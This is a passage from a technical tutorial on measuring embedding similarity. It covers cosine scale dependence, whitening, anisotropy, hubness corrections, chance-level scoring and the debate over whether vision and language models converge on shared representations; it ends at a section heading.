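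Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the effect in hidden layers. If the next step multiplies a hidden vector h by weights W, then replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ gives the same output, where D can now be any invertible matrix. Cain inserted such transformations into two small trained image classifiers, and their predictions stayed identical. In a network for handwritten digits, the cosine of a pair changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of the ten nearest neighbours stayed the same (an overlap of 0.72, counted as shared items divided by all items on either list). In a network for photographs, a stronger transformation changed the single nearest neighbour for 37% of images.

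Cain chose the distortions, so these numbers don't measure how distorted a normally trained network is. The networks were also small, and he transformed only a layer that fed directly into a linear classifier. Inside a transformer, normalisation layers and the connections that carry vectors from one layer to the next allow fewer such changes.

Bouhsine (2026) replied directly to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepting their derivation but blaming the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length one, stretching a dimension would generally violate that constraint, so D can no longer be chosen arbitrarily. Many current embedding models, including the image–text model CLIP and the sentence-transformers family, normalise their vectors inside the training loss. Normalising only after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching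 has already changed the vectors' directions.

Bouhsine's proof has a gap, because changes in different dimensions can cancel. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at one but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such a rescaling preserves every length only if the changes cancel for every item at once, which is very unlikely in a large and varied set, so his practical advice still holds.

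### Whitening as a way to fix the scale

When retraining is impossible, whitening offers a standard choice of scale. It transforms the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate. Let Σ be the average of hhᵀ over the pool. Whitening replaces each vector h by Σ^(−1/2)h, so the dot product of a and b becomes aᵀΣ⁻¹b. If the training run had instead ended with every vector multiplied by some invertible M, Σ would be MΣMᵀ, and

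(Ma)ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ (Mb) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

The cosines between whitened vectors are therefore the same for every equivalent solution. Carrington and colleagues achieve uniqueness by imposing the same condition during training, and Cain recommends reporting similarities under a fixed choice of this kind.

Whitening gives a unique answer, but that answer can still be useless. If the pool has only as many items as the vectors have dimensions, whitening makes all the items perpendicular, which is the extreme case above. The pool should be many times larger than the number of dimensions. Whitening also amplifies directions in which the vectors barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise. It is probably most useful as a stress test, because neighbours that stay on the list after whitening don't depend on the scale that training happened to reach.

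### When a few directions dominate

Anisotropy can make cosine similarity misleading even when training fully determines the cosine values. People often describe anisotropic vectors as lying in a narrow cone, and measure the effect by averaging the cosine over random pairs. That average doesn't separate a fairly harmless problem from a serious one.

Suppose that every vector has length one, and add to all of them the same component of length 3, perpendicular to every original vector. Two vectors with cosine s now have cosine (9 + s)/10. Unrelated items score 0.90 instead of 0, but the order of the neighbours is the same. Real vectors differ in length, so a shared component can change the order somewhat, but subtracting the mean vector removes that component. A more serious problem arises when the vectors differ a great deal along one or two directions, because those directions then largely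 determine which items count as neighbours, regardless of the information in the several hundred others.

In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and scored them by rank correlation with the labels in seven datasets of sentence pairs. Parupudi also calculated the share of each encoder's variance that falls on its single most variable coordinate. This share predicted how much the best alternative would improve on cosine, with a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without the most extreme encoder. The average cosine of random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. For example, no other measure improved on cosine by a usable margin in E5-large, where that average was 0.70, but other measures did help in Mistral-7B, where it was only 0.47.

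Parupudi called an encoder anisotropic if its most variable coordinate held more than 1% of the variance.

| | Nine anisotropic encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Rank correlation with cosine after removing ten leading directions | 0.417 | about 0.588 |

GPT-2 was the worst case. One of its 768 coordinates accounted for 41% of the variance, and random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

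The 1% threshold needs adjusting for other kinds of vector. If the variance were spread evenly, each of 768 coordinates would have 0.13% of it. With 50 coordinates, which is plausible for a table of players, each would have 2%, so the threshold would class even perfectly spread vectors as anisotropic. It is more sensible to compare the largest share with one divided by the number of coordinates.

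A model's training method doesn't reliably predict whether its vectors are anisotropic either. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine objective but was anisotropic, while the vectors of multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model, were well spread. A model's age doesn't predict anisotropy, since *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured it in six recent large models and found about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic one.

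### Removing directions or changing the measure

The standard repair for dominant directions, sometimes called all-but-the-top, takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean vector μ from every vector x.
2. Find the directions u₁, u₂, … along which the centred vectors vary most, using principal component analysis.
3. Subtract the parts of each vector that lie along the first few of these directions, which gives x′ = (x − μ) − Σ (uᵢ · (x − μ)) uᵢ. Then calculate cosines as usual.

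Whitening gives every direction equal weight, whereas this gives the leading ones no weight and leaves the rest alone.

On Parupudi's anisotropic encoders, removing one leading direction raised cosine's rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.364, and removing ten raised it to 0.417. The advantage of the best alternative measure fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions instead reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the effect didn't come from losing just any ten dimensions. This doesn't prove that the size of the leading directions was the whole problem, since removing a direction also removes any information it carries.

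That information is useful on the well-spread encoders, where removing ten directions lowered the correlation by 0.014. Removing them could do more harm in a small or specialised pool. If the leading direction in a set of player vectors separates goalkeepers from everyone else, removing it would hide the kind of role the check is meant to find. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which more evenly spread vectors tend to help with similarity and retrieval, but classification and clustering benefit from different properties.

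The cause of the anisotropy also affects whether a repair can work. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes much of the anisotropy in language models' token vectors to Adam, a widely used optimiser. Those vectors are almost evenly spread around their mean, so subtracting the mean should be enough. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that joining different texts into a long one concentrated the embeddings strongly and changed their neighbours a lot, whereas repeating the same text had only a small effect on either. No later transformation can fully recover differences that blending has erased, and the same caution applies to averaged player vectors with cosines near 1.0.

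One can also change the measure instead of the vectors. A rank-based measure ranks each vector's coordinates by size and correlates the two sets of ranks. Let a = (100, 1, 2, 3), b = (90, 3, 2, 1) and c = (80, 1, 2, 3). The cosine similarity of a to both b and c is above 0.999, because the first coordinate is much larger than the rest. The rank correlation is 0.2 for a and b but 1 for a and c. On the anisotropic encoders, the rank-based measure gained 0.053 over cosine, almost as much as choosing the best alternative for each case. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, gained 0.028.

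*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) reports a wider advantage for its measure, recos, which agreed with human judgements better than cosine did on all 11 models tested. Recos reaches its maximum whenever two vectors have their coordinates in the same rank order. Parupudi did not test recos, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but his results give little reason to expect a large gain on the well-spread encoders he tested.

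Rank-based measures depend on the choice of axes, a drawback that neither comparison was designed to show. Rotating a set of vectors leaves every cosine unchanged but can change the rank order of the coordinates within each vector. Matrix factorisation and word2vec do not determine the rotation, so a rank-based neighbour list for their vectors would be partly arbitrary. Removing directions is the safer fix for these vectors.

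### Bias against frequent words

Cosine can also treat common and rare items differently. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues studied this in BERT, an encoder from 2018, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022). They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had marked whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the word's contextual vectors over the last four layers. They counted a cosine above 0.8 between the two averages as "same meaning", a threshold they tuned on the training pairs.

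Among the most frequent tenth of examples, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but the cosine threshold accepted only 25%. Frequent words tend to have more senses, but the effect remained when Zhou and colleagues looked only at same-meaning pairs and controlled for the number of senses, the part of speech and the exact word form. It also appeared between different words in a second dataset, after they controlled for human ratings of similarity.

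Their explanation is that a frequent word's occurrences are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they embedded ten occurrences and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing them all. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A two-dimensional example shows how this could lower the cosines. A query vector just touches the edge of the ball. Seen from the origin, a larger ball covers a wider range of angles, but the range close enough to the query to count as similar stays the same, so a smaller share of the occurrences falls within that range. The argument is about similarity between words, and Zhou and colleagues say it does not explain why a frequent word is less similar to itself across sentences.

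In a neighbour check, a rare word may therefore rank above an equally similar common one. A simple correction isn't enough, since adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosine increased the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. It is better to compare candidates of similar frequency, or to report results separately for common and rare items. Removing leading directions may help with static word vectors, because according to *Kronecker Embeddings* those directions mostly encode frequency, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this on BERT.

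### Hubs

Some items, called hubs, appear in a great many neighbour lists, including those of items they have little to do with. We can find them by using every item as a query and counting how often each one appears among the others' k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because each query returns k neighbours, so with k = 10 an item that appears in 300 lists is a hub. Items with a count of zero, called antihubs, are just as important, because no query retrieves them even when they would be the right answer.

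High dimensions make hubs more likely. If points are drawn from a normal distribution with many independent coordinates, any two are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between x and y is close to ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest is therefore slightly nearer to almost every other point. Because all the distances are similar, this small advantage is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists. Deleting that point just lets the next most central one take its place.

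Cosine similarity ignores vector length, but for every query it favours candidates that point close to the pool's average direction. If m is the mean of all the vectors after scaling each to length one, a candidate's average cosine with the pool is the dot product of its scaled vector with m. Subtracting the mean before calculating cosines reduces this bias toward the average direction.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, show that points spread uniformly over a sphere produce no hubs, even in high dimensions, because no point is more central than another. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating hubs as a consequence of high dimensions regardless of the distribution. Following earlier work, Salvy et al. attribute hubs to differences in density. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where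 points are more crowded, so points in crowded regions fill most of the places in nearest-neighbour lists. Real embeddings are unevenly crowded even after rescaling to length one, so cosine reduces hubs without removing them.

Salvy and colleagues measured hubs in four image encoders and an audio encoder. They counted how often each item appeared in other items' lists of five nearest neighbours, then divided the average count for the top 1% of items by the average for all items. Without hubs, this ratio should be slightly above 2, and fewer than 1% of items should be antihubs, which appear in no other item's list. The best result came from DINOv2 on the ImageNet photographs, with a ratio of 4.4 and 10% antihubs. DINOv3, the model family used in the *germany* example, had ratios of 8 to 10 and 20% to 26% antihubs on four sets of photographs.

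Language models have hubs too. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, compared the vectors that five models use to score each possible next token. They counted a token as a hub if it appeared in at least 100 lists of ten neighbours. Their results for vectors scaled to length one, which give the same ranking as cosine, were:

| Model | Number of hubs | Lists that contain the largest hub |
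|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 153 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 213 | 480 |
| Mistral-7B | 42 | 5,908 |
| Llama-3-8B | 157 | 9,633 |
| OPT-6.7B | 131 | 17,868 |

Most of the largest hubs were junk, such as padding markers, strings of punctuation from computer code and placeholder words. Cosine nearly eliminated hubs in OLMo, but not in Llama. With Euclidean distance, OLMo had 182 hubs and Llama had 154.

Hubs are sometimes correct results. Nielsen and colleagues also ranked tokens by the probability a model assigned to each as the next token. The hubs in those rankings were *the*, *and*, commas and other common tokens, which are often the right prediction. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time on one dataset, compared with 28% for other predictions. Inspecting the largest hubs before correcting any will often show whether they are errors.

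### Correcting for hubs

Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, comes from research on word translation. It lowers the score of candidates that are close to everything. For each item x, let r(x) be its average cosine with its own k nearest neighbours, taken from the other set when the query and the candidates come from different sets. The corrected score of query q and candidate c is

CSLS(q, c) = 2 cos(q, c) − r(q) − r(c)

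For a single query, r(q) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their order and can be left out. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.70 with the query and an average cosine, r(c), of 0.68 with its own neighbours, while another candidate has 0.62 and 0.45. The hub scores 1.40 − 0.68 = 0.72 and the other candidate scores 1.24 − 0.45 = 0.79, so the other candidate moves ahead.

*MINER* (2026) explains that CSLS is convenient because its only setting, k, has little effect on the results, whereas the inverted softmax needs tuning on held-out data and mutual proximity needs a model of how the distances are distributed. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that, for searches between images and text, corrections that rescale the scores work better than those that re-centre the vectors.

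Salvy and colleagues compared seven corrections on their image and audio embeddings. Before correction, the top 1% of items had, on average, 8.8 times the typical count, and 20% of items were antihubs. Scaling the vectors to length one reduced these figures to 6.0 and 12%, and CSLS reduced them to 3.2 and 4%. An older method called ICDM did best in all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder, with a ratio of 1.7 and practically no antihubs. ICDM repeatedly rescales the distances until every item has the same average distance to its nearest neighbours.

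Those figures show that the corrections spread the places more evenly, but they don't measure whether the new neighbours are better. Salvy and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which methods of this type improved nearest-neighbour classification. But r(c) is also high for an item that has many close relatives. In a pool with 80 very similar left backs and one sweeper, CSLS would push the left backs down even for a left-back query. The corrected list should therefore appear beside the original.

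### Which checks to run, and in what order

Repairs for the earlier problems change the measurements for the later ones, so the order matters.

1. Read the training objective. If it normalises the vectors, or penalises the size of both tables separately in a linear model, the cosines have a defined scale. If it only uses dot products, retrain with normalised vectors or compare the model's predictions instead. When neither is possible, whiten the vectors and keep only the conclusions that hold both before and after.
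2. Calculate the cosine for a few thousand random pairs. If the average is far from zero, subtract the mean vector and calculate it again. A cosine of 0.8 means little where random pairs average 0.75.
3. Find the share of variance on the largest coordinate and on the leading principal directions, and compare both with an even spread. If one or two dominate, remove leading directions one at a time and watch the score on labelled pairs, with random directions as a control. If the variance is well spread, leave the vectors alone.
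4. Plot each candidate's frequency in the training data against its average similarity to the queries. If they are related, match the candidates by frequency or split the results into frequency bands.
5. Count how often each item appears in the neighbour lists, and read the names of the top twenty. Delete junk items from the pool, then apply CSLS if unrelated hubs remain. Recount afterwards, because deleting hubs can create new ones.

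If one match still looks strange, the axis-by-axis breakdown of Yamagiwa and colleagues can show which axes produce it, and it includes a significance test. With 300 axes, any one axis typically adds or subtracts no more than about 0.003 from the cosine of two unrelated words. For *ultraviolet* and *light*, only the spectra axis and a chemistry axis, which contributed 0.030, passed the test after a correction for testing 300 axes.

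The labelled pairs used to choose a repair should be separate from those used to report the final result. Someone who tries every combination of measure, number of directions to remove and hub correction on the same queries will probably find one that makes the neighbours look better than they are.

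## Building the candidate pool and scoring against chance

A nearest-neighbour search always returns k items, however poor the matches are. If the query is the only lighthouse in a pool of photographs, its nearest neighbour might be a factory chimney. Someone who sees only the results can't tell whether the model fails to distinguish lighthouses from chimneys or the pool had no other lighthouse.

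Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pool size in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They searched for the nearest neighbour of each of 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, first within that set and then among a million. The average cosine with the nearest neighbour rose from 0.799 to 0.906 for images, embedded with DINOv2, and from 0.502 to 0.757 for captions, embedded with the language model OpenLLaMA. In the small pool, some nearest neighbours were unrelated in meaning to the query. Printing the cosine beside each neighbour helps, because a value barely above that of random pairs suggests that the pool contained no good match.

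### Duplicates and items from the same source

Copies of the query in the candidate pool make a search look more successful than it is. The most basic copy is the query itself, which many search libraries return as its own nearest neighbour with a cosine of 1. Forgetting to exclude it can produce a perfect hit rate.

Koepke and colleagues started with 3.58 million Wikipedia images and had 2.49 million left after they removed near-identical ones. They reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint of its coarse pattern of light and dark, and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. They also removed repeated captions, such as "coat of arms", which appeared 2,716 times. Among the examples they inspected from their largest pools, most of the matches on which an image model and a language model agreed were still near-duplicates, such as the same picture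 cropped a few pixels differently.

Fingerprints don't catch items that share a source without being copies. Two passages from one article share names and vocabulary, two frames from one video share lighting, and two passes from one match share players. Any of these similarities can make two items neighbours, whether or not they share the property under test. The simplest remedy is to exclude everything from the query's own article, video or match. Scoring the check with and without this exclusion shows how much of the result came from shared sources.

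### Three scores for one ranking

Suppose someone searches a pool of 100 words for the neighbours of three animals, and counts a neighbour as correct if it is the same kind of animal. Correct neighbours are in bold.

| Query | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trout | river | **salmon** | lake | **carp** | boat |
| sparrow | **finch** | **robin** | nest | **wren** | **thrush** |
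| beetle | engine | garage | bumper | road | **ant** |

The hit rate at k is the share of queries with at least one correct item among the k nearest. At k = 3, *trout* and *sparrow* succeed and *beetle* fails, so the hit rate is 2/3, or 0.67.

Precision at k is the share of the k neighbours that are correct, averaged over the queries. For three queries with 1, 2 and 0 correct neighbours at k = 3, it is (1/3 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.33.

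Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item. For three queries whose first correct items are at ranks 2, 1 and 5, it is (1/2 + 1 + 1/5) / 3 = 0.57.

The hit rate suits questions with one right answer, such as a country's capital. When there are many right answers it is lenient, giving *trout* and *sparrow* the same score although *sparrow* has the better list. Precision separates them, but it can't reach 1 when the pool has fewer than k correct items. With a single correct capital, precision at 10 can't exceed 0.1. Mean reciprocal rank doesn't require choosing k, but it is much more sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Moving the first correct item from second place to first adds 0.5 to a query's score, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 0.01.

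### What chance would give

If m of the N candidates are correct, a random ordering has an expected precision of m/N at every k. The expected hit rate is one minus the probability that all k neighbours are wrong:

1 − (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … (k factors)

With 10 fish among the 100 candidates for *trout*, chance precision is 0.10. The chance hit rate is 0.27 at k = 3 and 0.67 at k = 10, so finding a correct item among the ten nearest neighbours for two thirds of such queries would be no better than chance. With only one correct item, the chance hit rate is k/N. For the capitals in the study by Gjølbye and colleagues, this is 10/1,560, the 0.6% they reported. The chance reciprocal rank for one correct item is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / N, or about 0.05 for 100 candidates.

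When classes differ in size, each needs its own chance level. The part-of-speech results of Hershcovich and colleagues for skip-gram with a window of 15 are an example. If their pool had held only their query words, the chance level for each part of speech would be its share of those words. The last column of the table uses this assumption to rescale each score s by its chance level c, as (s − c) / (1 − c), so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1.

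| Queries | Neighbours with the same part of speech | Chance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 66% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Adjectives | 39% | 26% | 0.17 |
| Verbs | 41% | 14% | 0.32 |

Nouns have the highest raw score but the lowest rescaled score. An average over all queries would mostly reflect the nouns, so it is better to report a score for each class or to average the class scores with equal weight.

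When the chance score is awkward to calculate with a formula, for instance because items have several labels, shuffling the labels can estimate it instead. Each shuffle reassigns the labels at random but leaves every neighbour list unchanged, and the score is then recomputed. A few hundred repeats give the average chance score and its spread. The spread matters when the pool has hubs, because one favourable label on a hub improves many lists at once.

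A small number of queries also adds uncertainty. The 60% hit rate for capitals comes from 60 countries, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 72%. The whole interval is far above 0.6%, but two models that scored 55% and 65% on the same countries might not really differ.

Hand-picked examples can also look good by chance. With 100 queries and a chance hit rate of 27%, a random ordering would yield about 27 lists with a correct item in the top three, more than enough to fill a table of five. A paper should choose its printed examples at random or fix their queries before the search, and report the score over all queries beside them.

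### Raw inputs and an untrained model

The items may already have been similar before they reached the model, so a score well above chance doesn't show that the model learned anything. Two baselines check for this, and both should use the same queries, pool and scoring as the main test.

One baseline is to run the same search on the raw inputs, such as pixel values for images, word counts for texts, or total passes, total shots and average pitch position for footballers. If average position is enough to make left backs each other's nearest neighbours, the embedding may only be preserving that information.

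The other baseline is the same network with random weights. A layer of random weights with many outputs roughly preserves the angles between its inputs, so similar inputs still get similar vectors. In the test of capitals, the untrained network's score was nearly three times chance. That hardly matters beside the trained model's 60%, but it could account for most of a weaker result.

The untrained model is little use as a baseline for static vectors, because they start out random and their neighbours score at chance. Static vectors need a raw-input baseline instead, based on spelling similarity or counts of which words occur together. For other models, the fair comparison is with whichever of the two baselines scores higher.

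### Agreement between image and text models

The best evidence on pool size comes from a dispute about whether image and text models converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or words. Its main evidence was a test on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, in which the nearest neighbours from more capable language models overlapped more with those from vision models.

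Their measure, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score, needs no labels. The vision model embeds the images and the language model embeds the captions. For each pair i, let A(i) be the k pairs with the nearest images and B(i) the k pairs with the nearest captions. The score is the average overlap:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

If the three nearest images to a picture of a harbour belong to pairs 4, 9 and 12, and the three nearest captions to its caption belong to pairs 9, 12 and 30, the overlap is 2/3. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, since each search compares vectors from only one model.

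If the two models are unrelated, each of the k items in A(i) has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being in B(i), so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, that is just under 0.01.

### What happens when the pool grows

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 queries and enlarged the pool to a million Wikipedia pairs, then to 15 million web pairs. The score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with the original 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

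The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the score at k = 10 went from 14 times chance to about 12,000 times chance. Reporting only multiples of chance would have suggested that agreement had risen sharply, even though the two models shared only about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues argue that the absolute overlap is the relevant measure here, because two identical representations would agree fully at any pool size.

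They also checked whether the measure would fall sharply for any two models, and it didn't. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept a score between 0.59 and 0.62 as the pool grew to a million, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The score between images and text still fell when they chose the layers afresh for each pool size, and also when they replaced the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words.

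The web images came from a different source than the queries, which may have contributed to the drop. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, avoided this problem by drawing nested pools of 256 to 16,384 images from a single dataset. Across 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the median score at k = 10 fell from 0.091 with the smallest pool to 0.0085 with the largest. Each doubling of the pool halves the score expected by chance. By their fitted slopes, it cut the measured score by about a third for vision–language pairs, by 14% for pairs of vision models and by 1% for language models that differed only in their random initialization.

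Agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the pool, keeping it at 1% of the items, or 150,000 neighbours in the largest pool. Two models can share many of these neighbours for a car photograph just by separating vehicles from everything else, even if they place different cars closest to it. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original test captured only coarse categories. With more candidates, the vision model might retrieve a car in the same pose while the language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both are good matches.

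Another of their results, however, suggests that vision and language models share some structure finer than coarse categories. They correlated the models' distances between pairs of ImageNet photographs, using long captions for the language models. Agreement between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models over all the photographs, and 77% to 85% within single categories. If the models shared only coarse categories, we would expect the percentage to be lower within categories. Two vision models may also agree less within a category, though, which would make their level easier to approach.

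The composition of the pool matters as well as its size. With one photograph per ImageNet category, pairs of vision models scored 0.48 to 0.68. With twenty per category, they scored 0.73 to 0.82, because each model's nearest neighbours could all be other photographs from the query's category. Related items can also lower the score. When Koepke and colleagues gave each caption up to 12 generated images, agreement between images and text at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. An image's nearest neighbours were now mostly other images of the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbours still had to be different captions.

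An ordinary neighbour check can use the same design. The tester keeps the queries fixed, draws nested random pools of, say, 1%, 10% and 100% of the items, and plots the score both for a fixed k and for k set to a fixed share of the pool. If the claim is that the embedding separates broad groups, only the fixed-share score needs to stay high as the pool grows. Testing a claim about finer distinctions, such as which full-backs play alike, requires a small k and the largest pool available.

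### Testing agreement by shuffling the pairs

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, went back to the same 1,024 pairs with a different worry, which was that some of the reported agreement would also appear between unrelated models. They tested this with permutations:

1. Compute the score for the true pairs.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image gets a random one, and compute the score again. The vectors stay the same and only the pairing changes.
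3. Repeat this 200 times.
4. Put the 201 scores in order, including the true one, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. At most 5% of the scores can lie above it.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one) / 201. The smallest possible value is therefore about 0.005.
6. Rescale the true score to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to 0 if it is negative.

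If the true score were 0.135 and the threshold 0.012, the calibrated score would be 0.123 / 0.988, or 0.124.

The test assumes that any pairing would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Items from the same article or match break that assumption. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which either move items only within their group or move whole groups together.

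Calibration matters more for centred kernel alignment (CKA) than for the neighbour score. CKA compares the similarities of all pairs of items, and its chance level rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wide models can score as similar even when they are unrelated. The neighbour score's chance level is k/(n − 1) regardless of the models' width.

### The effect of picking the best layer

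Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models will agree most, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. The last layers are a poor default, since they never gave the highest agreement in the layer-by-layer comparisons in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026).

Taking the maximum score over all pairs of layers inflates the result even when the two models have no real similarity. If each of 20 unrelated comparisons had an independent 5% chance of passing a threshold, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Comparing each layer of a 24-layer model with each layer of a 32-layer model gives 768 comparisons. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the inflation is smaller than it would be if the comparisons were independent, but it still grows with depth.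 Deeper models are usually more capable, so this inflation can be mistaken for the trend that the hypothesis predicts.

Gröger and colleagues correct for the search over layers by repeating the whole search in every shuffle. Each time, they apply one shuffle to all the layers of a model, recompute every comparison and keep the maximum. They then compare the true maximum with these shuffled maxima. They confirmed on simulated models with no real similarity that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the best does not correct for the search. Similarly, an analyst who checks 32 layers against labels and reports the best hit rate should shuffle the labels repeatedly, record the best hit rate across the 32 layers each time, and use those maxima as the chance level. Choosing the layer on one set of queries and scoring it on another also works.

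Agreement about neighbours remained after this correction. Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the correlation between the neighbour score and the language model's capability stayed near 0.85, while the same correlation for CKA dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the items' overall geometry.

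Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods are not really local, because the test again used ten neighbours out of 1,024. Correcting for chance hardly affects their own argument, since it changes scores by at most 0.009 at that pool size and by less in larger pools. The two findings are compatible, because shuffling establishes that the agreement is not due to chance, while enlarging the pool shows how fine-grained it is.

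Shi and colleagues found a weakness in the CKA result. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the maximum depends on the layer with the highest chance level, which need not be the layer where the models agree most. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layers were fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration didn't change the sign of the correlation in any of the four families they tested. This weakens Gröger and colleagues' evidence against convergence in overall geometry, but it doesn't establish convergence, since two of the families had only three sizes each.

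The neighbour score is itself sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme coordinates before normalising the vectors. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the correlation between the neighbour score and model size in the BLOOMZ family, measured at the middle layers, went from 0.84 to −0.92. Papers that report a trend in this score should therefore describe their preprocessing and, ideally, also report the trend without the optional steps.

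### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared two measures that differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole pool and depends on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effects of these two differences.

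They compared models' minimum spanning trees to get a measure that covers the whole pool but ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree over n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. This score exceeded chance in all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability, much as the neighbour score did.

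They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for 0.39. At that setting the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6%, and the link with capability faded as well. You and colleagues conclude that models come to agree on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole pool, but much less on how far apart the items are.

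The claim about the whole pool is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so if two models give many items the same nearest neighbour, their trees will share many links. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the overlap showed no clear trend with model size. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score at k = 1. The finding about distances doesn't depend on the trees, since it also holds for ordinary neighbours.

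Caption quality also affects the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models' agreement with DINOv2 no longer rose with their scores on reasoning tests. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models with DINOv3 and found that the trend returned with careful, detailed captions. The correlation between agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with those captions, 0.59 after they shortened the captions to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions. They found no reliable correlation for a test of school mathematics. They used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs throughout, so their result also concerns the nearest 1% and does not address Koepke and colleagues' point about fine distinctions.

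Herbst and colleagues also provided a realistic upper reference, which most neighbour checks lack. On their two cleaner datasets, where chance is 0.01, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. Two models of the same kind, both for images or both for text, scored around 0.5. CLIP, which was trained on matched images and captions, scored only 0.32 and 0.29. So 0.3 is a high score for an image model and a text model, although it means that they share only three of every ten neighbours.

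## Separating role, identity and context

A score far above chance may not show that the embeddings encode role, because items that share a role often share other things too. Two left backs at one club have the same team-mates and face the same opponents. Two presidents appear in the same news stories, and two tissue samples from one hospital have passed through the same scanner.

### When team-mates fill the list

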